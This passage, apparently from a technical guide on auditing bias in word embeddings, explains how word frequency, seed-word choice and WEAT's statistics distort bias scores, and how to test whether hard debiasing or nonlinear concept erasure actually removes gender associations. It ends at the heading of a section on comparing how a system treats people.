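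According to the researchers, the scores reflect the difference in frequency between the two lists. In this corpus "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Embeddings encode frequency as well as meaning, so frequent words have similar vectors. Suppose word vectors differ only in their second number, which grows with frequency, and "he" is at (1, 3) and "she" at (1, 2). A very frequent word at (1, 4) has a cosine of 0.997 with "he" and 0.976 with "she", so it scores as male. A rare word at (1, 0.5) has cosines of 0.71 and 0.80, so it scores as female.

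Ethayarajh and colleagues identified a second effect, caused by the lengths of the vectors. A vector's length depends on the word's frequency, and cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. For example, a word that has a dot product of 2 with both "she" and "he" is unbiased under the debiasing theorem. But if its own length is 2 and the lengths of "she" and "he" are 4 and 5, its cosines are 0.25 and 0.20. Equal dot products give equal cosines only if the dot products are zero or the two seed words are equally frequent. The researchers thought common gender pairs were roughly equally frequent. In the Wikipedia corpus, "girl" and "boy" are, but "man" is almost twice as frequent as "woman".

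Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, changed the frequency of "he" directly. They deleted random sentences containing it until about 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences remained, while the frequency of "she" barely changed. Random deletion should leave a word's rate near the remaining occurrences of "he" about the same, so a log ratio should hardly move. The cosine scores moved a lot:

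| method | what happened as "he" became rarer |
|---|---|
| skip-gram | frequent words moved towards "she", others stayed about the same |
| FastText | words of every frequency moved towards "she", until all of them leaned female |
| GloVe | frequent words moved towards "she", rarer words towards "he" |

In GloVe, "war" and "battle" could end up scoring as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". Scores for african/european and rich/poor shifted similarly when the researchers changed the frequency of one word in the pair.

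Changing the training settings doesn't solve the problem. The researchers tried 78 combinations of method, window size and other options on shuffled text, and cosines depended on word frequency in all of them. They suggest choosing seed lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents before training until the two groups' words are equally common. In the Wikipedia corpus, the eight male words together occur about three times as often as the eight female words. Removing the pronouns and possessives lowers the ratio to about 1.4, but the score then leaves out the words that writers use most to refer to women and men.

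### Shuffling the text as a check

An auditor who has the training corpus can use the same experiment to see how much of a score frequency alone could produce:

1. Prepare the corpus exactly as for the real embedding, and record how often each seed word and each audited word occurs.
2. Put all the words in random order across the whole corpus. Shuffling only within sentences would leave most words near their original neighbours.
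3. Train new vectors with the same software and settings. Repeat with several shuffles, such as the five that Valentini and colleagues used, and average each word's score over them.
4. Sort the vocabulary into frequency bands, for example 10,000 to 30,000 occurrences, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled scores in each band.
5. Compare each audited word's real score with the band for its frequency.

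Suppose "teacher" has a real score of −0.01, where negative means male, and shuffled words of similar frequency average −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The real score is three standard deviations to the female side of what frequency alone produces, so "teacher" may lean female even though its score looks neutral. A word of similar frequency with a real score of −0.04 would look male only because of its frequency.

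Subtracting the shuffled score from the real one would probably correct too much. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues found that frequency dominates the vectors even more in shuffled text, where there is no meaning to learn, than in real text. The comparison is more useful as a warning. If the shuffled band is far from zero, the auditor should rely on the log ratio for words of that frequency.

The check takes computing time. On a four-core desktop, skip-gram needed about two hours for each pass through the 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia. An auditor without the corpus can still plot the scores from a pretrained embedding file against frequency rank. A trend across the vocabulary suggests distortion but can't prove it.

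### Removing frequency before gender

If frequency distorts the bias direction, it can also weaken hard debiasing. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of frequency by duplicating the sentences containing "boy" in a corpus and retraining GloVe. The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its direction shifted relative to those of the other pairs.

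Double-Hard Debias removes one additional direction from the word vectors before removing the usual gender direction. Earlier work had found that the directions along which word vectors vary most, their principal components, tend to encode word frequency, so the method tests these as candidates. For each one, it removes the component, applies hard debiasing, and sorts the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without using their gender labels. It then chooses the component whose removal makes the clusters match gender least well. This was the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

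The table gives the share of words that the clusters matched to the right gender, where 50% is chance, for the most male and most female words in the original GloVe vectors:

| vectors | top 100 | top 500 | top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original GloVe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| hard debiasing | 59.0% | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| Double-Hard Debias | 51.5% | 55.5% | 59.5% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because the program chose the component using the same clustering test. The WEAT scores, which the program did not use to make that choice, hardly differed between the two methods. For careers and family, the score was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias.

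Wang and colleagues also trained a system to work out whom a pronoun refers to. On one set of test sentences, it scored 29.0 points higher when the right answer fitted a gender stereotype than when it went against one. The gap was 19.7 points with hard debiasing and 7.7 with Double-Hard Debias, but applying hard debiasing to every word, including gendered ones, already reduced it to 10.4. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) describes the improvement from Double-Hard Debias as marginal.

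The results also don't establish that the removed component represents frequency. The program chose it because removing it made gender harder to recover, but removing some other gender-related direction could have the same effect. An auditor shouldn't assume that vectors edited this way are free of frequency distortion.

### A different pair can give a different answer

The same word in the same vectors can score as male with one pair of seed words and female with another. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions in the Google News vectors with each of the ten usual gender pairs. On RIPA, the projection measure from the previous section, "surgeon" scored as male with she/he and female with woman/man. Only about a quarter of the professions scored in the same direction with all ten pairs.

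The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They also compared singular with plural forms, and checked whether the measures recovered the gender of animal words such as "lioness" and "rooster":

| measure | between the ten pairs | singular and plural | animal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference between two cosines | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
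| gender lean of the 100 nearest neutral words | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

With the pair she/he, the cosine measure classified "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female. Even capitalization affected the results, as the directions from gal/guy and Gal/Guy agreed hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.03 for the cosine measure.

The ten pairs' difference vectors are similar, with an average cosine of 0.5, but a word's projections onto them can still have different signs. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) have a cosine of 0.5, but a word at (0.3, −0.4) has a projection of 0.3 on the first and −0.2 on the second. When Zhang and colleagues replaced man/woman with king/queen, 91 of the 320 professions changed direction, although Ethayarajh and colleagues had claimed that the replacement would make a negligible difference.

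Some of these reversals are minor, because a word with a score near zero can change sign after a tiny shift. But about two-thirds of the time, changing the pair also moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores for common words. The plural test is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues assume that "surgeon" and "surgeons" carry the same social bias, but writers may use the two forms differently. An auditor can check this by counting how both forms are used in the text. If their log ratios agree but their projections don't, the text is unlikely to have caused the difference.

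*[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a replication study, set out to test earlier claims that the result also depends on the order of the seed words, how they are paired and how similar in meaning they are.

Analogies have a related weakness. In the famous analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", "man" and "woman" are already very similar, with a cosine of 0.77, so subtracting "man" and adding "woman" moves the vector for "computer programmer" only a little. The answer is likely to be one of its neighbours, such as "homemaker", which has a cosine of 0.50 with "computer programmer". The same arithmetic completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the famous analogy isn't evidence of bias. Similarity explains why the answer is close to "computer programmer", but not why "homemaker" came ahead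 of other close words. The researchers attribute that to noise, but they didn't test this explanation.

### How WEAT turns small differences into large scores

WEAT has the same problems with frequency and seed words because it uses cosines, and it has others of its own. Researchers still use tests of this kind on newer models. In *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo apply a variant to embeddings from OpenAI and Google and report results separately for different ranges of word frequency.

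Ethayarajh and colleagues showed how easily the choice of words can determine the result. They compared "door" with "curtain", two words that are neutral by definition:

| attribute words | difference in association | effect size | p-value | WEAT's verdict on "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0.0 | more male |
| woman / man | 0.071 | 2 | 0.0 | more female |
| girlish / boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |

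The effect size is always 2 or −2 in a test like this. Let s₁ be the cosine of "door" with the first attribute word minus its cosine with the second, and let s₂ be the same for "curtain". WEAT divides s₁ − s₂ by the standard deviation of the two values. Each value lies |s₁ − s₂|/2 from their average, so that is also the standard deviation:

effect size = (s₁ − s₂) / ( |s₁ − s₂| / 2 ) = ±2

A difference of 0.0001 would give the same effect size as a difference of 1. (Software that divides by n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation returns ±1.41 instead.) The p-value, which is the share of possible regroupings of the target words that give a larger difference than the observed one, is equally uninformative. Two words have only two arrangements, so the p-value is 0 if the difference is positive and 0.5 if it is negative.

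Published tests use longer lists, and their effect sizes vary. But WEAT still measures how well two groups of words separate relative to their spread, not how strongly either group is associated with one attribute over the other. If an edit shrank every association to a tenth of its size, the effect size would not change. A score can therefore stay high after debiasing even if the associations are much weaker.

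Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, criticise WEAT for averaging each target word's cosines with the attribute words and then treating the averages as its data. They simulated 16 target words and 16 attribute words, drawing all 256 values from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, so there was no bias to find. They deliberately picked a sample with an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. In its individual values, the two groups differed only slightly, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.005 to 0.061 for one attribute list and −0.03 to 0.009 for the other.

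The average of eight independent values varies only about a third as much as a single value. WEAT divides by the spread of such averages, so a shift that is small compared with the variation among individual words can look large. The score therefore gives false confidence to readers who take it as a description of how individual words relate.

One of the simulation's results looks wrong, however. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report that about 38% of 10,000 bias-free samples had an effect size at least as extreme as the 1.27 in their example. With 16 independent words in two groups of eight, a t-test calculation puts the chance of an effect that large in either direction below 1%. WEAT's p-value can therefore be valid for the exact attribute words in the test, but it doesn't show whether other words for "career" or "family" would give the same result, which is usually what readers want to know.

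Their alternative is a Bayesian model that treats every cosine distance as a separate data point. It estimates each group word's average distance from four kinds of words: stereotypes of its own group, stereotypes of other groups, neutral words about people, and unrelated words. It gives an interval for each word and for the whole list. On the usual short lists, the intervals were fairly wide. Words for religions, for example, were not systematically closer to stereotypes of their own religion than to those of other religions. With intervals this wide, such short lists can't support firm claims, including a claim that the embedding is neutral.

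The model also showed changes that a single score hides. Hard debiasing moved an averaged score for religion in Reddit vectors from 0.859 to 0.934, where 1 is supposed to mean no bias, with a p-value of about 0.0000003. But the relative distances for most religious words changed little, and those for "muslim" did not change at all. Neutral words about people also moved, although they needed no debiasing.

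### When zero is not the neutral point

A score that subtracts one similarity from another places every word on a line between two poles, even words unrelated to either, and those words don't necessarily score zero. The FastText vectors in which every word leaned female are an extreme case. The problem seems small on average for gender in the Google News vectors, where Zhang and colleagues found a mean cosine score of −0.001 over 48,088 common words and all ten pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.053.

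A race axis is harder to build because its two sets of names may differ in more than race. If one group's names are more common in the corpus, or mostly occur in foreign news, ordinary words may sit closer to the other group's names. *Anchoring race* (2026) compared ways of building a race axis. Axes between sub-Saharan African and European names were more stable than those from other name categories, and matched human ratings most closely. American names generalised less well, so a list of names from American studies may not work on text from elsewhere.

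A set of unrelated control words, such as "table" and "puzzle", provides a baseline. If they average 0.06 towards the European names, a word at 0.06 is unremarkable and a word at zero leans towards the African names relative to that baseline. The controls should be about as frequent as the audited words. The auditor should also report the similarity to each pole separately, because a word close to both poles and a word close to neither can both score zero. Reporting only the difference between the two genders' scores would hide a pattern that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found in the Reddit vectors, where gendered words were about 0.6 away from the stereotypes of both genders but about 0.9 away from neutral words.

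### An interval for a single word

Even with good seed words, a rare word's position in the vector space is uncertain. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, developed GloVe-V to estimate this uncertainty without retraining. If the neighbour vectors stay fixed, finding a GloVe vector for one word is a weighted regression on that word's log counts. The errors of the regression then give the uncertainty in the vector:

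Σ_w = σ_w² [ Σ_c f(#(w, c)) u_c u_cᵀ ]⁻¹

Here σ_w² measures how badly the vector reproduces the word's counts, u_c is the neighbour vector of context word c, and f is the weight GloVe gives to each count. The sum covers every context word that occurs with w. More context words and higher counts make the sum larger and its inverse smaller, so frequent words have less uncertain vectors. The formula works only if the word has more distinct context words than its vector has dimensions.

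To get an interval for a bias score, the auditor draws a few thousand versions of the vectors for "nurse", "she" and "he" from the distributions GloVe-V estimates, recalculates the score each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. Ready-made GloVe files may not be suitable, because the original program adds the target and neighbour vectors together, while GloVe-V's distributions describe only the target vectors.

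This interval is calculated with the corpus held fixed. Retraining on resampled documents instead tests whether a few documents determine the result. Vallebueno and colleagues explain that the two methods can disagree in either direction. A rare word used the same way in many documents may look stable under resampling even though its vector fits the counts badly, while the vector of a common word found in only a few documents may fit well but change whenever resampling leaves those documents out. Neither interval corrects for word frequency or poor seed words, so a distorted score can still have a narrow interval.

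### Checks to run on a disagreement

When a vector score and a log ratio disagree, the auditor can start with the cheapest checks:

1. **Vary the seeds.** Recalculate the score with each pair separately, with pairs of similar frequency, and with singular and plural forms of the audited word. Fix the list of pairs in advance, since "door" and "curtain" show that a determined analyst can find a pair for almost any conclusion. If the sign changes between reasonable pairs, report the range.
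2. **Calculate an interval for the word.** Use GloVe-V for GloVe vectors trained in-house. If the interval includes both zero and a lean as large as the one in the text, the vectors can't settle the question.
3. **Retrain the embedding.** Besides changing the random starting values, train on resampled documents. For an audit of racism in South African news, *Tracing Bias to Its Sources* trained ten word2vec models, each on 3,900 articles resampled from a collection of 27,140. Ten models can reveal a result that changes sign, but a 95% interval needs many more.
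4. **Shuffle the text.** Compare the word's score with the shuffled scores for its frequency band, using the same seeds as in the real audit.

A disagreement that passes all four checks probably comes from the edit, the training or the text. If any check fails, the auditor should report the log ratio with its interval and say that the vector measure is unreliable for this word.

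## Testing whether the removed association can be recovered

After hard debiasing, a word's vector can have zero projection onto the gender direction and still carry gender associations elsewhere. An auditor can check for these with a recovery test, in which a program predicts from the edited vectors alone which gender each word used to lean towards. The program usually succeeds after hard debiasing, but the meaning of this result depends on how the tester labelled the words.

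### Why words that were used alike stay close

The cosine between two vectors of length 1 is the sum of two parts. One is the product of their values along the bias direction, and the other is the dot product of everything else. Subtracting the projections deletes the first part and leaves the second. The vectors for "nurse", "receptionist" and "captain" from the account of hard debiasing show the effect:

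| pair | cosine before | cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| nurse, captain | −0.36 | 0 |
| receptionist, captain | −0.06 | 0.35 |

"Nurse" and "captain" differed in gender and shared nothing else, so the edit removed their opposition but left "nurse" and "receptionist" close.

Real vectors usually change less than these. In the Google News vectors, occupation words had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. For two words with that value, the gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their cosine similarity, so removing it barely changes how similar they are. If "nurse" was close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" before the edit, it still is afterwards. Anyone who knows that those neighbours are associated with women can guess that "nurse" is too.

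### The 2019 experiments

Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed this effect and called it indirect bias, but did not measure how widespread it was. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured this in *Lipstick on a Pig* for hard-debiased word2vec vectors and gender-neutral GloVe. They took the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases in each set and removed any with capitals, digits or punctuation, any longer than 20 characters, and any on that method's own lists of gendered words. That left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for gender-neutral GloVe. They labeled each word with its projection on the he–she direction in the corresponding vectors without debiasing.

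They then ran three kinds of test:

- **Clustering.** The k-means algorithm sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups by distance, without seeing the labels.
- **Neighbours.** For each word, they calculated the share of male-labelled words among its nearest neighbours and correlated that share with the word's original projection.
- **Classification.** They took the 2,500 most male and 2,500 most female words, trained a support vector machine on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. This classifier can draw a curved boundary between the groups.

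| test | word2vec, original | word2vec, hard-debiased | ordinary GloVe | gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests using first names such as "Amy" and "John" instead of words like "girl" and "brother", which debiasing handles well. All three results remained significant in both sets of vectors, although one was only just significant for hard debiasing (p = 0.047).

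The classifier is the most informative of these tests. K-means separates words by whatever differs most among them, so it can miss gender even when gender is easy to recover. The clusters matched gender less well in gender-neutral GloVe than in the hard-debiased vectors, but the classifier predicted gender more accurately. The lower clustering scores that Wang and colleagues reported for hard-debiased GloVe therefore don't prove that the association was gone.

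All the accuracy figures are for the words with the strongest gender lean. The most female words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", which is female by definition but was missing from the exclusion list. "Burly" and "journeyman" were among the most male. A classifier would probably do worse on words with a weaker lean, which make up most of the vocabulary.

### What the labels measure

The labels in these experiments come from the original embedding, not from counts. High accuracy therefore shows that the edited vectors still predict the old projections, but it doesn't directly show that they predict how the text uses the words, which can be quite different. For instance, a classifier that labeled "architect" as male would match the skip-gram vectors but not the Wikipedia counts.

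Word frequency causes a similar problem. It distorts the original projections, so a classifier could recover some of the labels just by separating common words from rare ones.

Labeling words by their log ratios in the corpus avoids much of this problem. A successful test then shows that the edited vectors still distinguish words that appear near mentions of women from those that appear near mentions of men. The auditor can also include words such as "ballpark", whose skew was mostly absent from the original vectors, and leave out words whose confidence intervals are too wide to label.

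A drawback of corpus labels is that some are wrong. If 5% of them are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier will score about 95%. The auditor should therefore compare the classifier's accuracy on the edited vectors with its accuracy on the unedited ones, using the same labels, rather than with 100%.

### "All vestiges of gender"

Ethayarajh and colleagues, who proved the debiasing theorem, respond to the clustering result in the same paper. They point out that debiasing with a partial list of word pairs is "not equivalent to erasing all vestiges of gender", and suggest that this may explain why words still cluster.

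The reply is right as a defence of the theorem. If every sentence about a nurse in a corpus had a copy with the genders swapped, "nurse" would occur equally often with "she" and "he" and would count as unbiased. But it would still occur near "ward" and "patient", as "midwife" does, so the vectors for "nurse" and "midwife" would be close. A program that grouped these words together would not contradict the theorem.

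The reply is weaker as a defence of hard debiasing, because Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted gender to have less influence on how close neutral words are to each other, which is what the neighbour test examines. The length of the list also does not seem to be the whole problem. Ravfogel and colleagues found that removing all ten differences between the usual pairs left gender much easier for a linear classifier to detect than removing ten learned directions did.

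Gonen and Goldberg also conclude more than their evidence supports when they say that debiasing mostly hides bias. Words that lean female often share a subject, such as health or clothing, so some of the recovered signal probably reflects subject rather than gender, and their tests don't separate the two.

### Removing more directions

In the June 2026 study by Kresin and colleagues, the average projection collapsed after removing one direction along which gender pairs differ, but removing more directions reduced the WEAT score slowly and unevenly. The score should have fallen steadily if the remaining association lay in those other directions, so the associations that WEAT measures apparently don't line up with the differences between gender pairs.

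The researchers also measured the damage to the vectors in two ways. The first was the average distance each vector moved, which had to grow with every removal because the components are at right angles and each one can only add to the distance. The second was neighbour stability, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that stay the same after the edit. This fell overall as they removed more components, although the geometry doesn't guarantee that it will. The result suggests a dilemma, because intact neighbourhoods keep the vectors useful but also make the association recoverable. The published curves are normalised, so they don't show how many neighbours changed.

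*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment on CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as vectors in the same space. The experiment tested an earlier method that finds the 100 of CLIP's 512 coordinates that best predict gender and replaces them with neutral averages. On photographs of faces, logistic regression identified gender with 94.7% accuracy before the replacement and 94.0% after it, compared with 50% for guessing.

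Removing directions learned from the labels worked much better:

| learned gender directions removed | accuracy for gender |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% |
| 5 | 67.7% |
| 10 | 59.3% |

But removing ten directions learned from age labels lowered the accuracy for gender even further, to 55.5%. An edit aimed at one attribute can evidently destroy information about another. The labels came with the photographs, not from the vectors, so these results avoid the circularity of the word experiments. However, they concern faces rather than words, and replacing coordinates is a cruder edit than hard debiasing.

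### Erasure aimed at nonlinear classifiers

Linear concept erasure is guaranteed to work only against linear classifiers, so several recent methods also target nonlinear ones. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the mismatch with maximum mean discrepancy, which in the form they use is zero only if two distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. In the cascaded version, LEACE first removes the linear signal, and LEOPARD then works on what is left.

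They tested it on 21,996 GloVe words, labelled male-leaning, female-leaning or neutral by their original projections. A small neural network then tried to recover the labels from the edited vectors. The last column of the table is the correlation between the vectors' cosines and human ratings of word similarity:

| vectors | dimensions kept | male or female | three groups | match with human ratings |
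|---|---|---|---|---|
| original GloVe | 300 | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 298 | 96.3% | 81.1% | 0.69 |
| cascaded LEOPARD | 275 | 87.3% | 68.1% | 0.73 |
| cascaded LEOPARD | 200 | 65.2% | 45.4% | 0.64 |
| cascaded LEOPARD | 125 | 51.8% | 36.3% | 0.64 |
| cascaded LEOPARD | 25 | 50.1% | 34.2% | 0.49 |
| guessing | | 50% | 33.3% | |

After LEACE, the network still classified 96.3% of the male and female words correctly, so an auditor who ran only a linear probe could have passed vectors that still let a slightly better classifier tell the two groups apart. Bringing the network's accuracy close to chance required removing more than half of the dimensions. At that point, the drop in the word similarity score from 0.70 to 0.64 looks modest, but the ratings cover only 196 word pairs, too few to measure it precisely.

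How much a method appears to remove also depends on how thoroughly it is tested. Saillenfest and Lemberger applied an earlier nonlinear method, KRaM, to BERT vectors of short biographies. Their network then identified the subject's gender with 56.4% accuracy, 2.9 points above chance. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) ran several nonlinear probes on the same kind of data and reported the accuracy of the best probe. In the comparable test, the best of the earlier methods, which included KRaM, left accuracy 8 points above chance. Across all their comparisons with biographies and tweets, this margin ranged from 8 to 14 points. Different implementations may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results, but a stronger set of probes would also produce such a difference.

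Akbari and colleagues did reach chance with their method, Obliviator, but it made the vectors less useful. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports a better trade-off. Its method trains one network to compress each vector and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version and the gender label. Since the second network receives gender separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any gender information that remains. On the biographies, when a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender was down to about 56%, a classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator.

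A proof shows that the method erases gender information completely if the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed vectors are independent of gender, but training may achieve neither. The proof also assumes that everything else in the vectors is unrelated to gender, which is unlikely for word vectors because the contexts that associate "nurse" with care overlap with those that mention women. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* warns that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee" and that insufficient erasure can create a false sense of protection.

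### Four tests at the Financial Conduct Authority

In January 2025, the UK's financial regulator published *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi, 2025), which shows how much tests of the same edit can disagree. The researchers present it as research, not as guidance for firms. They took three sets of static vectors (GloVe, word2vec and spaCy) and generated single-word vectors from three language models (BERT, SBERT and GPT-2), with a shared vocabulary of 58,264 words. They hard-debiased each set for gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and socioeconomic background, one after another, and ran four tests before and after.

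Debiasing reduced direct bias to nearly zero in most cases, as intended. WEAT detected fewer stereotypes than the researchers expected even before debiasing, and debiasing removed or weakened most of them. But the number of biased answers to 95 analogies rose in all six embeddings, for example from 17 to 33 in GloVe. Most of the increase concerned disability, socioeconomic background and ethnicity, while the count for gender hardly changed.

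The rise in biased analogies may be partly a side effect of the method. After debiasing, every analogy about men and women produced "uncle" in GPT-2, and ten of the 15 about rich and poor produced "unemployed" in spaCy. Both words were in the defining pairs. Hard debiasing leaves the words in those pairs with a value along the bias direction and sets that value to zero for other words, so adding "woman" and subtracting "man" probably moves the result towards a defining word. Incorrect answers of all kinds also increased, from 33 to 66 in GloVe.

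For the last test, Dwyer and colleagues followed the 2019 classifier experiment but gave each word the majority label among its five nearest training words. This rule recovered the original gender label for 92% of the unseen GloVe words and was more than 77% accurate for every embedding and characteristic.

That consistency is a reason for caution, because some of the labels had little to do with the characteristic they were named after. In GPT-2, the most extreme words for disability included "quartered", "angering" and "excavators", yet the classifier recovered those labels too. The edit may have failed in BERT and GPT-2, since the average direct bias stayed high. More generally, the numbers in a word vector are correlated, so the remaining ones can help predict a removed value, whatever that value meant. For example, if one coordinate is usually about half of another, it can still be estimated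 from the other after it is deleted.

### Running a recovery test

The auditor first labels the words, excluding any that are gendered by definition. A word counts as female-leaning if the whole interval for its log ratio, estimated by resampling documents, is above zero, and male-leaning if the whole interval is below zero. The auditor then pairs each female-leaning word with a male-leaning word that occurs about as often, so that the classifier can't rely on frequency. The test should include words with a moderate lean as well as the extremes.

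Next, the auditor sets aside words for testing. Related forms such as "nurse", "nurses" and "nursing" should go on the same side of the split, or the classifier can rely on near-copies of words it was trained on. If the debiasing method learns from labels, as LEACE and LEOPARD do, the auditor must fit it without the test words. Repeating this over five splits lets every word serve as a test word once.

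Logistic regression is a good first probe because it is quick, and a high score is enough to show that the association can be recovered. If it scores near chance, the auditor should try several nonlinear probes, such as a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour rule and a small neural network. The auditor should choose among these probes and their settings using a separate set of validation words, because choosing the best one on the test words exaggerates its accuracy. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) notes that conclusions depend on the probe and on how the tester limits its complexity, so the audit record should include both.

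An accuracy figure means little without baselines. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 female-leaning and 1,000 male-leaning words and gets these invented results:

| what the classifier uses | accuracy on unseen words |
|---|---|
| nothing (always gives the same answer) | 50% |
| word frequency only | 52% |
| unedited vectors | 92% |
| unedited vectors minus one random direction | 92% |
| hard-debiased vectors, logistic regression | 84% |
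| hard-debiased vectors, best nonlinear probe | 87% |
| unedited vectors, one topic at a time | 76% |
| hard-debiased vectors, one topic at a time | 70% |

The unedited vectors are 42 points above chance and the debiased ones 37, so most of the signal survived. Frequency doesn't explain the remaining signal. Removing a random direction had no effect, so the small drop after debiasing comes from removing the gender direction. This control matters more for methods that remove many directions. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* cites earlier work in which, once linear classifiers had failed, further rounds of INLP did little more than random projections would.

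For the last two rows, the auditor accounts for subject matter by training and testing separate classifiers within medicine, sport and other topics. Accuracy is lower, which suggests that some of the original 87% came from recognising topics, although the smaller training sets may also have reduced it. Accuracy is still 20 points above chance, which is harder to explain by topic recognition.

Testing within groups can also reveal an association that the overall figure misses. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fitted separate linear probes within each class of a task and found that low overall leakage did not generally mean low leakage within the classes.

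An auditor without the corpus has to label words by their original projections on the gender direction and needs one more control. The auditor picks a random direction, labels words by their projections on it, removes that direction from the embeddings and runs the same test. If the classifier recovers 80% of these arbitrary labels, recovering 87% of the gender labels is much less striking.

### Reading the accuracy

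With 2,000 test words in equal groups, chance alone would produce scores between about 48% and 52% in 95% of tests. With 200 words, the range widens to 43% to 57%. A score of 55% would be clear evidence of a remaining signal in the larger test, but in the smaller one it would be within the range expected from chance.

If even one probe scores high, the edit did not remove the association. A score near chance shows only that these probes failed with this many labelled words, and the disagreement over KRaM suggests that another tester may do better. The auditor should describe such a result as "no better than chance with the listed probes" instead of "removed".

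A high classifier score does not show that a system will use the association. The classifier in the test was trained on labels that marked the association, while a hiring tool, for example, might or might not learn the same pattern from past decisions.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the association can be recovered for a particular word. At 87% accuracy, "nurse" could be among the 13% of words that the classifier got wrong. The auditor can look up the classifier's prediction for "nurse" from the split where it was a test word, then list the word's ten nearest neighbours before and after the edit, with their log ratios from the corpus. If eight of the ten lean female in the corpus both times, "nurse" is still surrounded mostly by female-leaning words after the edit.

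## Finding out whether the gap affects a system's decisions

A hiring tool may not use an association that a classifier can recover from its word vectors, or it may learn one from past hiring decisions that is absent from the vectors. It can therefore rank women too low even when its vectors are neutral, or treat everyone alike even when "nurse" leans strongly female in the corpus behind them. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to compare what the tool does for different people.

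### Who gains when a word becomes neutral

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, use a thought experiment to separate the two questions. In it, people live in the north, east, south or west, and each group uses another group's name as a negative word. Southerners, for example, say "northern" when they dislike something, while northerners never use the word. All the groups also share three words, one positive, one negative and one neutral, and each person uses their four words equally often.

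A program that learns to recognise sentiment from this text will treat "northern" as negative. Suppose each text is a single word, and somebody removes that association to make the program fairer to northerners. The program still classifies every northerner's text correctly, but its accuracy for southerners can fall from 100% to 75%, because a quarter of their texts were the word "northern".

Debiasing the words for a group improves performance for its members only if they use those words more often than other people or differently. Cabello and colleagues call the idea that they do the in-group affinity assumption, and cite several studies against it. In one study, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, since group members and outsiders use them very differently.

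The researchers also tested 13 language models to see whether the strength of a model's gender associations was related to the gap in its performance between men and women. They used three established tests to measure how strongly each model associated occupations with men or women. To measure the performance gap, they compared how often the model's guess for a missing word in a sentence matched the word men had chosen with how often it matched the word women had chosen. RoBERTa-base had one of the strongest associations on one of the three tests, but the smallest gap on one of the two performance measures.

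Cabello and colleagues conclude that the two properties are uncorrelated, but 13 models are too few to establish this. For one of their two WEAT variants, the published values give a correlation of about 0.19 with the gap in correct first guesses (95% interval roughly −0.4 to 0.7). These data are consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The thought experiment is the better argument, because a single case is enough to prove that one property does not guarantee the other.

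### Comparing how a system treats people

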